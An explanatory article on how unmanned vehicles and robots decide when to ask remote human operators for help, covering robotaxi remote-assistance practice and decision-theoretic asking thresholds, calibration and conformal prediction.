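# Human-machine teaming for unmanned vehicles: how often autonomous systems should ask humans for help

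## What it means for an unmanned vehicle to ask for help

Human-machine teaming for unmanned vehicles is the division of work between machines that drive, fly or sail themselves and the people who help them remotely. An unmanned vehicle is a car, aircraft, boat, submarine or ground robot with no human driver or pilot aboard. Many of these vehicles now handle most situations alone. When a vehicle encounters a situation its software can't clearly interpret, it can send a help request, which is a message asking a person to provide information, make a decision or take control. The person who answers, usually from a desk, is the operator.

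Each request for help takes the operator's time, delays the vehicle and interrupts other work. For some military vehicles, the radio message could also give away their position. If a vehicle does not ask, however, it may make an error that a person might have caught, so designers have to decide how often it should ask.

### One request from start to finish

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), which explains how the company's driverless taxis get help, gives a simple example. A car approaches a construction site where the cones stand in an unusual pattern, and its software cannot determine which lane they close. Suppose the car has stopped short of the cones. It asks an operator, whom Waymo calls a remote assistance agent, which lane is closed.

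Much of what outsiders know about what happens after a car asks for help comes from letters that seven companies, including Aurora (2026) and Zoox, sent to US Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. Waymo wrote that its system sends each request to an available human agent certified to handle that type of request. The agent sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a three-dimensional model of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video to see what led to the situation. On average, the car receives an answer within seconds. It checks the answer against current conditions, then uses or rejects it. The agent returns to a pool to wait for a request from another car.

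While a Waymo car waits for an answer, it keeps processing sensor data. According to Waymo, the car resolves the vast majority of requests itself before an agent answers, sometimes because the scene has changed. Its cars also send requests as an extra safeguard when they could proceed with confidence. In these confirmation checks, the vehicle has a plan and asks a person to approve it or confirm a fact. Industry guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2023) describes a narrower set of "triggers" for requests, limited to circumstances that exceed what the driving system is designed to handle. Two companies with equally good software could produce very different numbers of requests by following these two policies.

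If no answer comes, the vehicle needs a fallback, which may be to stop, loiter, return or carry on. Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, requires its trucks to stay safe without an answer, which might mean pulling off the freeway. Zilberstein (2015), in *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems*, describes a machine as being in a "live state" if it can reach its goal with human help, and at a "dead end" if it no longer can. A Mars rover in safe mode is in a live state because it keeps its battery charged and its link to Earth open, which gives engineers time to help. A rover with a flat battery and no way to recharge it is at a dead end. Zilberstein calls a system strong if its plans include human help and it stays safe even when that help is late or mistaken.

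The agent at the construction site gave remote assistance, which is advice from a distance while the vehicle keeps driving or flying itself. BSI (2023), the British standards body, describes this help as "event-driven" and excludes driving, fallback and urgent safety interventions from it. In teleoperation, a remote person directly controls the vehicle's motion. BSI calls this "remote driving" for road vehicles and gives the remote driver authority to overrule the automated system. Waymo reports that the auditing firm TÜV SÜD visited one of its centres in 2025 and checked, among other things, that its agents' work met the definition of assistance.

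### What does not count as a help request

Continuous monitoring relies on a person to notice trouble. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) rejects the comparison with aircraft dispatch because a dispatcher follows a flight from beginning to end, whereas the company's agents watch no car until it sends a request. Zoox's operators monitor the fleet but advise a car only when it asks, while Tesla's watch a queue of requests and cannot connect to a car at will. The weakness of relying on requests is that a car may not recognise that anything is wrong. After a shooting in Austin, Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) pointed to the limits of such systems when a vehicle or the public needs urgent intervention.

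An operator can also take over without being asked. *Autonomous Robot Control via Autonomy Levels* (Bush and Wang, 2017) describes planning software for a relief convoy after an earthquake. The software may request help from a human when the risk to part of the mission could exceed a limit the user has set. The operator can also take full manual control of chosen vehicles at any time, but this does not count as a help request.

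Legally required approvals do not depend on the vehicle's confidence. If a law required a person to approve every parcel drop by a drone, better software would not remove any of the approvals. May Mobility's driverless vehicles come close to this pattern because they submit driving choices that may fall outside pre-approved behaviour to an operator. These submissions still count as help requests, since the company could widen the approved range as its software improves.

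A lost-link procedure starts when the connection fails and the vehicle can no longer request help. Waymo's cars can drive on to a suitable place to pull over, and Motional's come to a controlled stop. The manoeuvre may look identical to the fallback after an unanswered request, but a vehicle that loses its link may not have needed help.

An alarm reports a condition without requiring a decision from the operator. A workable way to tell an alarm from a confirmation check is to ask whether a different answer from the operator would change what the vehicle does next. By that test, Waymo's collision alert is an alarm, although it resembles a confirmation check. It asks a person to confirm that a collision has happened, but Waymo designed the car to pull over with or without the confirmation. Assistance may still follow an alarm. After a Waymo car struck a student in Santa Monica, an agent in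 Michigan called 911 and later gave the car directions to the curb, according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The 911 call was emergency response, and the directions were remote assistance, whether or not the car had asked for them.

### Forms of help, from the cheapest to the dearest

The quickest requests to answer are yes-or-no questions, but a wrong answer can have serious consequences. Some of Waymo's simplest requests do not concern driving, and an agent only has to check whether the car is empty or clean. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a more serious case, in which a Waymo car stopped in Austin and sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent wrongly replied "No", and the car drove past the bus.

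A choice among options takes longer because the operator has to understand the scene well enough to compare them. The cone question is of this type, and so is Motional's procedure. When a Motional robotaxi stops at, for example, an unusual traffic control in a pickup area, it sends its proposed plan with the request for help. The operator can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two consecutive lane changes to get around congestion.

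Suggesting a path requires more of the operator, who has to work out a route that the vehicle did not find or would not normally take. In Waymo's example, an agent helps a car on a narrow, blocked street make room for a truck by using a private driveway, which Waymo's cars traditionally avoid. The car may refuse the suggested path or wait before taking it. In one Waymo video, a cyclist is about to enter the proposed route, so the car waits until the way is clear.

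All seven companies gave Markey some assurance that their vehicles would not follow unsafe advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report on their answers from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites the school bus case as a reason for doubt. In the other Waymo case, the car could detect the cyclist without help. In the bus case, the car asked because it needed help with what it had detected, so it had much less to check the answer against. The ability to reject advice therefore protects best against mistakes that the vehicle could have recognised alone.

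Direct control demands the most of any form of remote help, because it ties the operator to one vehicle and needs a link that carries live video one way and commands the other. Of the seven companies, only Tesla wrote that its operators may drive a car, and only after every other measure has failed. They can take control only at 2 mph or less, and the software caps their speed at 10 mph. This lets them move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. Waymo has a tool that comes close to direct control. A specially trained agent can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, to get it out of a lane on a fast road. By February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training. When remote help fails, Waymo and Motional can send staff to the vehicle.

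### From levels of automation to robots that ask

Researchers first tried to describe this division of work as a scale. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles, especially their manipulators and sensors, and set out ten levels of automation. At level 1 the human does the whole job. At level 5 the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the human approves, and at level 6 it announces the action in time for the human to stop it. At level 10 the computer decides whether to act and whether to tell the human. Later researchers objected that a single scale hides differences between gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. This matters for unmanned vehicles because a car can follow a path very well and still misread a row of cones.

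On that scale, the computer may propose an action, but it does not ask the human what it is looking at. Terrence Fong, Charles Thorpe and Charles Baur built robots that did. Their 1999 paper, *Collaborative Control*, proposed treating the human as an "imprecise, limited source of information", like any other noisy part of the system. Their *Robot as Partner* gives the example of a robot whose range sensors disagree about an obstacle. Alone, it can wait indefinitely, take a long detour, or drive on and risk damage. With collaborative control, it sends a camera image to the operator, who may see that it can drive through. The system chooses which questions to ask based on each one's priority, expiry time, and required expertise and accuracy. If nobody answers, the robot may increase its own autonomy. The 1999 paper appeared at a symposium on adjustable autonomy, the wider study of machines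 whose independence can change while they work. Fong and colleagues used dialogue to change it, while Bush and Wang's later software uses an estimate of risk.

### Why the level does not settle how often to ask

A level of automation describes who does what when a decision arises, but not how often a decision will need a person. Waymo classes its cars as Level 4 on the scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body. Within set areas or conditions, Level 4 cars drive, handle failures and stop safely without a human taking over. A car could meet that definition whether it requested help once a month or once every mile.

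Company records show that a vehicle's requests for help change with its software and surroundings. At Motional, about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles. By 2026, better lane changing and avoidance had cut that share to about 6%, although the operator's role was still to advise. Waymo reports that its requests per mile fell materially as its software improved. Requests can also rise because of conditions on the road, as they did when a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025 put out traffic signals. Requests also depend on whether the software takes people into account. Zilberstein gives the example of a vacuum cleaner that cannot climb stairs. If its software ignores people, it stops, but if it can text its owner to be carried up, it has a reason to ask once per floor.

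A designer needs to know whether the expected benefit of each request for help outweighs its drawbacks. A vehicle over-asks when it makes requests that fail this test, and under-asks when it acts alone even though a request would have passed. The designer separates the cases where the vehicle should ask from those where it should act alone using the asking threshold, which is the probability of error above which the vehicle should ask.

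*Robot, asker of questions* (Fong, Thorpe and Baur, 2003) describes how people reacted when a robot asked too many questions. Eight volunteers, in sessions of about an hour, drove a small robot around a cluttered laboratory while it sent them questions. The researchers triggered some of these with false sensor readings. The robot also sent the same question about power several times because its battery voltage fluctuated as it moved. One man received questions about temperature, a narrow gap and speed in quick succession, then ignored the robot until it refused to move. A woman set the temperature limit "really high so I won't be bothered again". Eight people are too few to support a recommended rate of questions, but their reactions suggest that unnecessary questions can worsen the answers to useful ones.

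Asking too rarely is harder to detect than asking too often, because there is no request to record. In AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman says frequent calls may be a problem for economies of scale but not for safety. He sees the danger in a car that should have called and is "driving confused without realizing it". This is a good reason to worry more about missed requests than frequent ones if the car can always stop safely. The reason is weaker if operators tire of questions, as Fong's volunteers did, because a careless answer can endanger a car that did ask.

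Public data are not yet enough to tell whether robotaxi fleets ask for help too often or too rarely. Markey asked the seven companies how often their vehicles use remote assistance and in what share of sessions the human's input changes the driving plan. None gave either figure. Waymo argued that the raw number of requests does not matter to how well its system performs, because the cars resolve most of them unaided. The count alone would mislead, but the share of sessions that changed the plan would help distinguish useful requests from those that only took up an operator's time.

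## When one question is worth asking

The simplest case has one vehicle, one available operator and one decision. The car at the construction site has picked the lane it judges open, and it can either drive on or ask. Let p be the probability that the car's choice is wrong, h the probability that the operator's answer is wrong, and L the loss from an error. Let c represent everything a request uses up, such as the operator's time and the car's delay.

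If the car acts alone, its expected loss is pL. If it asks and follows the answer, it pays c for certain and still runs the risk of the operator's error, so its expected loss is c + hL. Asking is better when

pL > c + hL

and dividing both sides by L gives the asking threshold:

p > h + c/L

Suppose an error costs $1,000, a question costs $10 and the operator is wrong 2% of the time. Asking is then worthwhile when the car's chance of being wrong is above 3%, which is the operator's 2% plus the 1% that the question adds ($10 / $1,000). A car with a 10% chance of being wrong expects to lose $100 by acting alone and $30 by asking, so the question saves $70. At 2.5%, acting alone costs $25 and asking still costs $30. The operator is still more accurate than the car, but that accuracy saves only $5, less than the $10 cost of the question. If each question costs $50, the threshold rises to 7%.

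As L grows, c/L shrinks towards zero, and the threshold falls towards h but never below it. A car with a 1% chance of error should not hand its decision to an operator who is wrong 2% of the time, however serious the error would be. When an error would be very serious, the designer needs a more accurate operator, a second check or a less dangerous manoeuvre.

How often a vehicle asks depends on both the threshold and how often its chance of error exceeds it. A delivery robot might make 1,000 decisions a day, with a chance of error above 3% in 40 of them and above 7% in 15. It should ask 40 times a day if questions cost $10 each and 15 times if they cost $50. Better software could reduce both numbers without changing the threshold.

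### Where the rule came from

In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier, which is software that sorts inputs into categories, should decline to answer. Under his rule, as described in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000), the classifier rejects an input if the probability of its most likely category is below a set threshold. Rejected inputs go to a slower procedure, such as sorting by hand. Chow proved that no other rule gives a better trade-off between errors and rejections, provided the classifier's probabilities are exactly right.

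If a mistake carries a penalty of 1 and a rejection carries a penalty of c, the classifier should answer only when it is at least 1 − c confident. In the two-category case, described in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), a classifier with c at 0.2 answers "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 80%, answers "no" when it is below 20%, and declines in between. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) explains that Chow's rule has no h because it is the special case in which the expert who receives the rejected inputs is always right.

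In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) allowed for an expert who makes mistakes. They proved that a system should defer when the classifier's expected error on an input is at least as high as the expert's, and they noted that the analysis can easily include a penalty for each query. Adding that penalty gives the asking threshold, with losses scaled so that L is 1. Their h is the expert's error rate on the particular input. An operator who is wrong 2% of the time overall may be wrong far more often about school bus lights at dusk, so the car should use the error rate for the current scene. In *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification*, Liu, Regol and colleagues (2026) apply the same sum of error and penalty to systems that choose between two models, one of which is more accurate but uses more resources.

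Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research applied similar reasoning to LookOut, a program that read incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting (*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, 1999). It could do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment. The value of each option depended on whether the user wanted the service, and LookOut chose the option with the highest expected value. This rule sets two probability thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking, and a higher one between asking and acting.

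A survey boat that picks up a sonar contact has the same three options: pass by, ask a human, or divert to inspect. The values below are invented and use a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Contact is the target | Contact is not the target |
|---|---|---|
| Pass by | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Divert | 1.0 | 0.3 |

With these values, the boat should pass by if the probability of a target is below 30%, ask between 30% and 80%, and divert above 80%. The range for asking isn't centered on 50% because missing a target and making a wasted trip do different amounts of harm, whereas the simple formula uses one L for every error.

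Horvitz let users set LookOut's thresholds directly, and pointed out that anyone who does so implicitly assumes a set of values. Outsiders can use the same reasoning to examine a fleet's policy. If each question costs $10, operators are wrong 2% of the time, and the cars ask only when their own chance of error is above 7%, the company is in effect treating an error as a $200 loss.

### A question that cannot change the action

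The value of information is how much knowing an extra fact before deciding improves the expected outcome. The tutorial slide *Value-of-Information* says a fact is worth nothing "if you will not change your decision". The answer to Waymo's collision alert has no value for the choice to pull over, though it may matter for deciding whether to call an ambulance.

An answer helps only if it changes what the car does, and the threshold formula already accounts for this. Suppose a car that is wrong 10% of the time (p) asks 1,000 yes-or-no questions of an operator who is wrong 2% of the time (h). The car would have made 100 errors alone, and the operator makes 20. If 15 of the operator's errors are on questions the car also had wrong, the answers correct 85 errors and introduce 5. The other 910 answers don't change what the car does. Asking therefore prevents a net 80 errors, which equals 1,000 ×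 (p − h).

Only 9% of those answers changed the plan, but the questions were still worth asking because each cost $10 and an error cost $1,000. A low percentage from a robotaxi company would therefore not show that its vehicles ask too often unless the company also disclosed what the corrected errors would have cost.

According to the same slide, free information cannot make a decision maker worse off. This is true if the decision maker can weigh the answer and disregard it. But a car that must obey the answer would do worse by asking an operator less accurate than itself, even if asking were free.

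Using the operator's answer to check the car's decision can work better than having the car obey it. Suppose the car proceeds if the operator agrees, and otherwise stops and takes a second look that costs $20 and always gives the right answer. The car is wrong 1% of the time and the operator 2%, and their errors are independent. They disagree in about 3% of cases, which adds roughly 60 cents to the average question. Both are wrong once in 5,000 cases, which adds 20 cents at $1,000 per error. If a question costs $5, the check costs about $5.80 in total, compared with $10 for acting alone. Under the simple formula, the car would not ask, because its 1% error rate is below the 2.5% threshold. This may be the best argument for Waymo's confirmation checks, though it is weaker if the same scenes mislead both the software and the operator.

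### Looking again, waiting and taking the decision back

Besides acting or asking, a vehicle can usually slow down, or move a little and look again. If the car with a 10% chance of error could cut that to 2% by spending $5 on a second look, its expected loss would be $25, less than the $30 for asking. If the second look only cut the chance to 4%, the loss would be $45 and the car should ask.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) analyses how long an agent should search for an answer before asking a person. The model concerns software agents that handle purchases and other tasks for one person, but a vehicle faces much the same choice. Each failed search makes it less likely that the answer can be found by searching, so the best policy is to search a certain number of times and then ask. In one example, the first search succeeds with probability 0.3, each period of delay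 carries a penalty of 1, and the person is available half the time. If the penalty for sending a question is at most 1.5, the agent should ask at once. If it is 3, the agent should ask after one failed search, and if it is 8, after three.

An agent may do better to ask sooner if it has other work to do while it waits. Wang and colleagues compare an idle agent with one that has another task that doesn't depend on the answer. In one setting, the idle agent should search first, while the busy one should ask immediately because it loses less time by waiting. The chance that a person ends up answering rises from 50% to 75%. By the same reasoning, a drone that can keep photographing other fields should ask earlier than one that has to hover.

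In another comparison, agents that can withdraw a question if they find the answer themselves also ask the person more questions, but the total cost falls slightly, from 3.60 to 3.55. Vehicles that can resolve a request before anyone answers it, like Waymo's cars, can therefore make many requests and still make good decisions.

The formula also treats c as fixed, but in practice it grows while the vehicle waits. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes this problem in the Electric Elves, software assistants that ten members of the research group used from June to December 2000. Each assistant had to find out whether its user would attend a meeting on time. An early version learned when to ask the user, but then waited indefinitely for an answer while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which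 the assistant decided alone. One assistant then wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when its time ran out. Another postponed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

Scerri and colleagues concluded that an agent should plan a whole sequence of handovers in advance. They write H(5)A for the sequence in which the human has five minutes to decide, after which the agent decides. A sequence can also include an action that gains time but has a drawback, such as postponing a meeting once by 15 minutes. A car can likewise gain time by pulling onto the shoulder before traffic builds up behind it. Under the assumptions they worked through, gaining time helps most when the chance of a reply is moderate, because the delay is unnecessary if the operator is about to answer and useless if the operator never will.

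They also proved that an agent should take a decision back when the expected cost of further waiting exceeds the advantage of the person's judgement over its own. In the $1,000 example with p at 10% and h at 2%, that advantage is $80. If an answer is on average 30 seconds away, the car should keep waiting if each second costs $1 (an expected $30), but take the decision back if each second costs $4 (an expected $120).

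If the harm from waiting builds up at a steady rate and a reply stays equally likely as time passes, a vehicle that was right to start waiting should never give up, because the comparison between waiting and acting never changes. A fixed time limit makes sense only if delay becomes more damaging as it goes on, or if silence suggests that nobody will reply. Even then, a vehicle that stops waiting and decides for itself can use its fallback instead of its doubtful plan.

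L needs more careful estimation when an error can't be undone. A boat that takes the wrong channel and turns round loses only some time, but if it runs aground, L must also include the loss of every later task it might have done. A boat that asks first can usually still act later, but after an irreversible act it is too late to ask. Scerri and colleagues let users handle such cases by forbidding the assistant to act alone, for example in the last five minutes before a meeting, whatever its calculations. A designer who distrusts the estimate of p for a dangerous manoeuvre can likewise forbid the vehicle to attempt it without asking.

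### Testing the premises

The argument for the threshold assumes that the designer can estimate p well, that all the losses can be measured on one scale, that each request can be considered separately, and that the vehicle should choose the option with the lowest expected loss. The threshold follows from these assumptions by arithmetic.

Estimating p is difficult, and Chow's guarantee doesn't hold if the estimate is poor. Fumera and colleagues showed that when a classifier's probabilities are off by different amounts for different categories, there may be no single threshold that picks out the right inputs to reject. They proposed a separate threshold for each category and tested it on 10,944 pixels from aerial and radar images of English farmland, sorted into sugar beets, carrots and three other classes. With one of their two classifiers, separate thresholds gave higher accuracy at every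 rejection rate up to 20%, and the other classifier gave similar results. The comparison is biased toward their method, because they chose the thresholds on the same test data they used to score them, and five adjustable thresholds fit any data set more closely than one. The idea still suits vehicles, since a car whose software is overconfident about school buses but not about cones could ask about buses at a lower stated probability of error.

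The premise is also less demanding than it looks. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out that the system only has to know whether the probability is above or below the threshold. If the threshold is 3%, mistaking a probability of 10% for 40% does not change the decision, but mistaking 1% for 5% does, so a designer should test the estimates most thoroughly near the threshold.

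Comparing outcomes on a single scale requires somebody to decide how much each one counts. In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) had people supervise a simulated robot that collected objects from grocery shelves. The robot earned 3 points for succeeding on its own and 1 for asking a person to do the task, and lost 4 for failing. Leaving aside the supervisor's power to step in, the robot should ask under those scores when its chance of failure is above two in seven, or about 29%. If a failure had lost it 18 points, the threshold would have been under 10%. The values are harder to choose on a public road, where somebody has to weigh an operator's time against a pedestrian's injuries. The company pays for the operator's time, but other people may suffer the injuries. If it counts only its own losses, it will set L too low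 and its vehicles will ask too rarely.

A request for help can also affect later interactions. In the grocery experiment, most participants were more likely to interrupt the robot when their trust in it was low, especially on difficult objects. Mangalindan and colleagues estimated that asking for help with a difficult object could raise trust, so one question can prevent later interruptions. In a second experiment, a policy that took trust into account outscored the best policy that ignored it.

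Whether a question is worth asking also depends on who else needs the operator. Wang and colleagues give an example with an urgent task A, whose agent will probably find the answer alone, and a less urgent task B, whose agent probably will not. With only those two tasks, the person should answer A first. If there is also a task C that only the person can resolve, B should go first, because A's agent will probably find its answer alone and leave the person free for C. No score computed from A and B separately could produce both orders. The formula still works if c includes the delay to everyone else, but the vehicle cannot calculate that delay from its own situation.

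The remaining premise is about expected loss, and most people do not follow it. They buy insurance that costs more than it pays out on average, partly because they imagine how much they would regret not having it after a fire. Jiang and Wang (2019), in *Respect Your Emotion*, built this anticipated regret into robots that decide whether to call a human. Their model compares asking with not asking for each outcome. If the robot would have been right, asking wasted c, and if it would have been wrong, asking saved L − c. An expected-value rule weights these differences by their probabilities. The regret model also distorts the probabilities, as people tend to, and gives large differences disproportionate weight.

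In a simplified version, suppose a mistake loses $1,000 (L), asking costs $10 (c), the chance of a mistake is 0.5% (p), and the operator is never wrong. Acting alone has an expected loss of $5, which is less than the cost of asking, so under the expected-value rule the robot would not ask. If regret grew with the square of the difference in cost, the robot would ask. Weighted by probability, the rare $990 regret of making an avoidable mistake would outweigh the common $10 regret of asking unnecessarily by about 49 to 1.

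Jiang and Wang simulated ten robots searching 1,000 cells for 100 objects, with help from one human who never made mistakes. The penalty for an error was 30. In the first condition, the robots' sensors were right 70% of the time, and the penalty for asking for help was 1.5 times the robot's place in the queue. In the second, the sensors were right 50% of the time, and the penalty for asking was 10 times the robot's place.

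| Condition | Rule | Requests answered | Objects found | Duration in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better sensors, cheap help | Regret | 970 | 100% | 385 |
| Better sensors, cheap help | Expected value | 349 | 66% | 168 |
| Poor sensors, dear help | Regret | 44 | 15% | 58 |
| Poor sensors, dear help | Expected value | 134 | 19% | 72 |

In the first condition, the regret-based robots found every object, but they made 621 more requests to find 34 more objects. With a penalty of 30 per missed object, finding those 34 avoided a total penalty of 1,020, so the extra requests were worthwhile only if the average penalty for each was below about 1.64. That is barely more than the penalty for a request at the front of the queue, and on average five robots were waiting. By the study's own penalties, the regret-based robots probably asked too often. For anyone who still prefers their result, as a rescue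 team might, 30 was too low a penalty for a missed object, and raising that penalty (L) would have made an expected-value rule ask more often too.

Jiang and Wang argue that robots should decide as the human would, because the human is responsible for the team, and that operators would find such decisions more acceptable. Their simulation could not test this, because it had no real operator and took its regret settings from one person in an earlier study. The regret model is a reasonable alternative to expected loss for describing how people decide. It is less practical for guiding vehicles, because a regulator would struggle to find the aversion to disaster inside a curve fitted to one person. If a designer raises L for disasters instead, the same aversion is visible and others can dispute the figure.

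## How a vehicle can tell that it needs help

To apply an asking threshold, a vehicle needs an estimate of p, the chance that its plan is wrong. That estimate usually comes from the same software that made the plan, so one fault can make both wrong.

### Calibration

A vehicle is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. To measure calibration, engineers take decisions with known right answers, group them by the vehicle's stated confidence and count the errors in each group. For example, a well-calibrated car that is 95% confident in each of 1,000 readings of lane closures will get about 950 right. If it gets only 880 right, its real chance of error is 12%. A car set to ask for help when its estimated chance of error exceeds 7% would then act alone all 1,000 times, because it puts that chance at 5%, when it should ask every time.

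In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found that the image classifiers of the time were typically overconfident. Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides a network's raw scores by a single number before turning them into probabilities. Engineers choose the number using examples left out of the training data. The ranking of the answers stays the same, so a car would pick the same lane, but the probability attached to that choice would be more accurate.

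A vehicle needs error estimates that separate hard scenes from easy ones, even if its estimates are well calibrated overall. Suppose a car makes 1,000 decisions and gets 20 wrong. Ten of the errors occur in 20 scenes with unusual cones, and the other ten are spread over 980 ordinary scenes. If the car estimates a 2% chance of error every time, it is calibrated on average, but it never asks for help if its threshold for asking is 3%. If it estimated 50% for the unusual scenes and 1% for the rest, it would still be calibrated, and asking for help in the 20 unusual scenes would prevent nearly half of its errors. Designers therefore have to check calibration for each kind of scene.

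### Fixed rules, doubt and disagreement

The simplest triggers are fixed rules that don't use probabilities. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical pair from work at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. A robot exploring unfamiliar ground alerts its operator if it moves less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds, or if the area it has explored does not grow for 10 seconds. The second rule detects a robot that keeps moving but stays within ground it has already explored.

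Operators can understand such rules immediately, and engineers can test them easily. But the rules respond only after progress has stopped, a delay that means a few lost seconds for a robot in a tunnel but may have much worse consequences for a car. They also measure movement, which is a poor guide to whether a plan is right, so a car driving smoothly down a closed lane would never set off a stuck timer.

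A vehicle can ask for help earlier if it uses the probabilities its software assigns to the possible answers. If the most likely reading of the cones has a probability of only 60%, the car has a reason to ask before it moves. Engineers often train several models on the same task, each from a different random starting point, and compare their outputs. Suppose five models estimate the probability that the left lane is open. They might all give 60%, or they might give 95%, 95%, 90%, 15% and 5%. The average is 60% either way, but when the outputs differ this much, the training data often contained few scenes like this one. If the models all give 60%, the image may be unclear, and driving a little closer might help. If their outputs differ widely, they may still differ after a closer look, so a person is more likely to be useful.

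Disagreement among models is stronger evidence that a vehicle needs help than agreement is that it doesn't. If five models are trained on the same data, and that data has no examples of a certain kind of lane closure, all five may give the same wrong answer when the vehicle encounters one.

Another approach trains a separate model to predict when the vehicle will fail. Engineers record many runs and mark which ones succeeded, and the model learns what tends to come before a failure. It can raise an alert even when the vehicle's own model is confident, for example at dusk if the vehicle has often failed then. Jiang and colleagues describe two earlier variants, in which robots asked for help when their expected performance fell (Chung and colleagues) or when they were in states they might be unable to reverse (Xie and colleagues). Neither variant considers whether the person's help will be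 useful, so a robot stuck in a dead end might ask an operator who can't see a way out either.

### Building a set of plausible actions

Planning with large language models changed the problem, because these models can produce a fluent plan for almost any instruction. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) proposed a method called KnowNo in *Robots That Ask For Help*. In one example, a person tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but the counter has a metal bowl and a plastic one. The language model writes several possible actions as a multiple-choice question, adds an option for "none of these", and assigns each a probability. KnowNo keeps every option with a high enough probability. If only one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks for help.

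The method for deciding what counts as plausible enough is conformal prediction, which statisticians developed well before robots used it. A car reading cones could use it as follows, with invented numbers. Engineers collect 99 past scenes for which they know the right reading. For each scene they calculate a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right reading. A high score means that the model considered the truth unlikely. They want the car's set of readings to contain the right one at least 90% of the time, so they sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th. (The general rule is to take the score at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, where N is the number of scenes and ε is the permitted share of misses.)

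Suppose the 90th score is 0.80. This means the right reading had a probability of at least 20% in 90 of the 99 scenes, so 20% becomes the minimum for new scenes. If the model gives 55% to "left lane closed", 30% to "right lane closed", 10% to "both" and 5% to "neither", the set contains the first two readings and the car asks for help. If the model gives 85% to the first reading and no more than 8% to any other, the car acts alone.

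With this procedure, the share of sets that contain the right answer stays on target even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. An overconfident model will have given some right answers very low probabilities, which lowers the limit and makes the sets larger, so the car asks for help more often.

The guarantee is an average over all scenes, and it holds if new scenes come from the same source as the old ones. At 90%, the right reading may be missing from about 100 sets in 1,000. If the car acts alone in 400 of those scenes, all 100 misses could be among them, and a quarter of its unaided decisions would be wrong. The misses could also cluster in a rare kind of scene. If a police officer directs traffic in 1% of scenes, the sets could miss the right reading in every one of them and the car would still meet its target. An average of 90% may be acceptable for a kitchen robot, but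 a car's designer would need a much smaller ε and a separate guarantee for each dangerous kind of scene, which takes far more than 99 examples.

KnowNo's guarantee that the robot will complete its task at the chosen rate also assumes that the operator always picks the right option when asked. The method doesn't account for the burden of a question or the loss from an error unless the designer works these out separately and chooses ε to match.

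Later researchers tried to relax the condition that new scenes must resemble old ones. In *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2025), Zhao, Simmons and colleagues had a robot adjust its limit as it worked, widening its range of plausible actions after a miss and narrowing it after a success. When the human expert began doing the task differently, the robot asked for help more often. Such a robot has to make some mistakes, and learn that they were mistakes, before it adapts, which is tolerable for a robot arm at a bench but much less so for a car at 65 mph.

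Other papers applied conformal prediction to the failure predictors described earlier. *SAFE* (Gu and colleagues, 2025) trained a detector on the internal signals of general-purpose robot models, and the detector could predict failures even in tasks it had not seen. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used only successful runs to build a detector that raises an alarm when a new run looks too different from them. Calibrating on successful runs limits false alarms, so at a setting of 5%, about one successful run in 20 should trigger one. But it does not guarantee what share of failures the detector will catch, which matters more for safety.

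### Learning from past interventions

The CSIRO researchers wanted a robot to ask for help when it was unlikely to make progress alone and a person was likely to improve matters. Their software predicts, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much progress the robot is likely to make if it carries on alone and how much it is likely to make if a person steps in. The second prediction plays much the same role as the operator's error rate, h, in the asking threshold, except that it varies with the situation.

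The software bases both predictions on the last 100 time steps of the robot's speed, movement, explored area and time since its last alert, and on maps of the obstacles around it. It learned to make them from recorded missions. To train the first prediction, Jiang and colleagues measured progress only while the robot was working without a person's directions. To train the second, they measured how much new ground the robot covered after each intervention.

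A third part of the software makes the decision itself. At every step it estimates the total future reward from asking and from carrying on, and picks the higher. The robot earns 1 point for a step that adds explored area and loses 1 for a step that does not. If it asks, a person helps and progress follows, the reward is

r = 1 + 10 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

where Δ is the increase in explored area. Since Δ is positive in these cases, the reward lies between 6 and 11 points. Help that leads to no progress loses the robot 1 point. If nobody responds to an alert, the robot loses 1 point if it then makes progress alone and gains 1 if it stays stuck, because the alert was justified.

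These rewards only lightly discourage interrupting the operator. The penalty for an unnecessary alert is no larger than the penalty for a single unproductive step, while the reward for a useful alert is at least six times the reward for a productive step. A company whose operators are busy would need to raise the penalty for unnecessary alerts and retrain the software.

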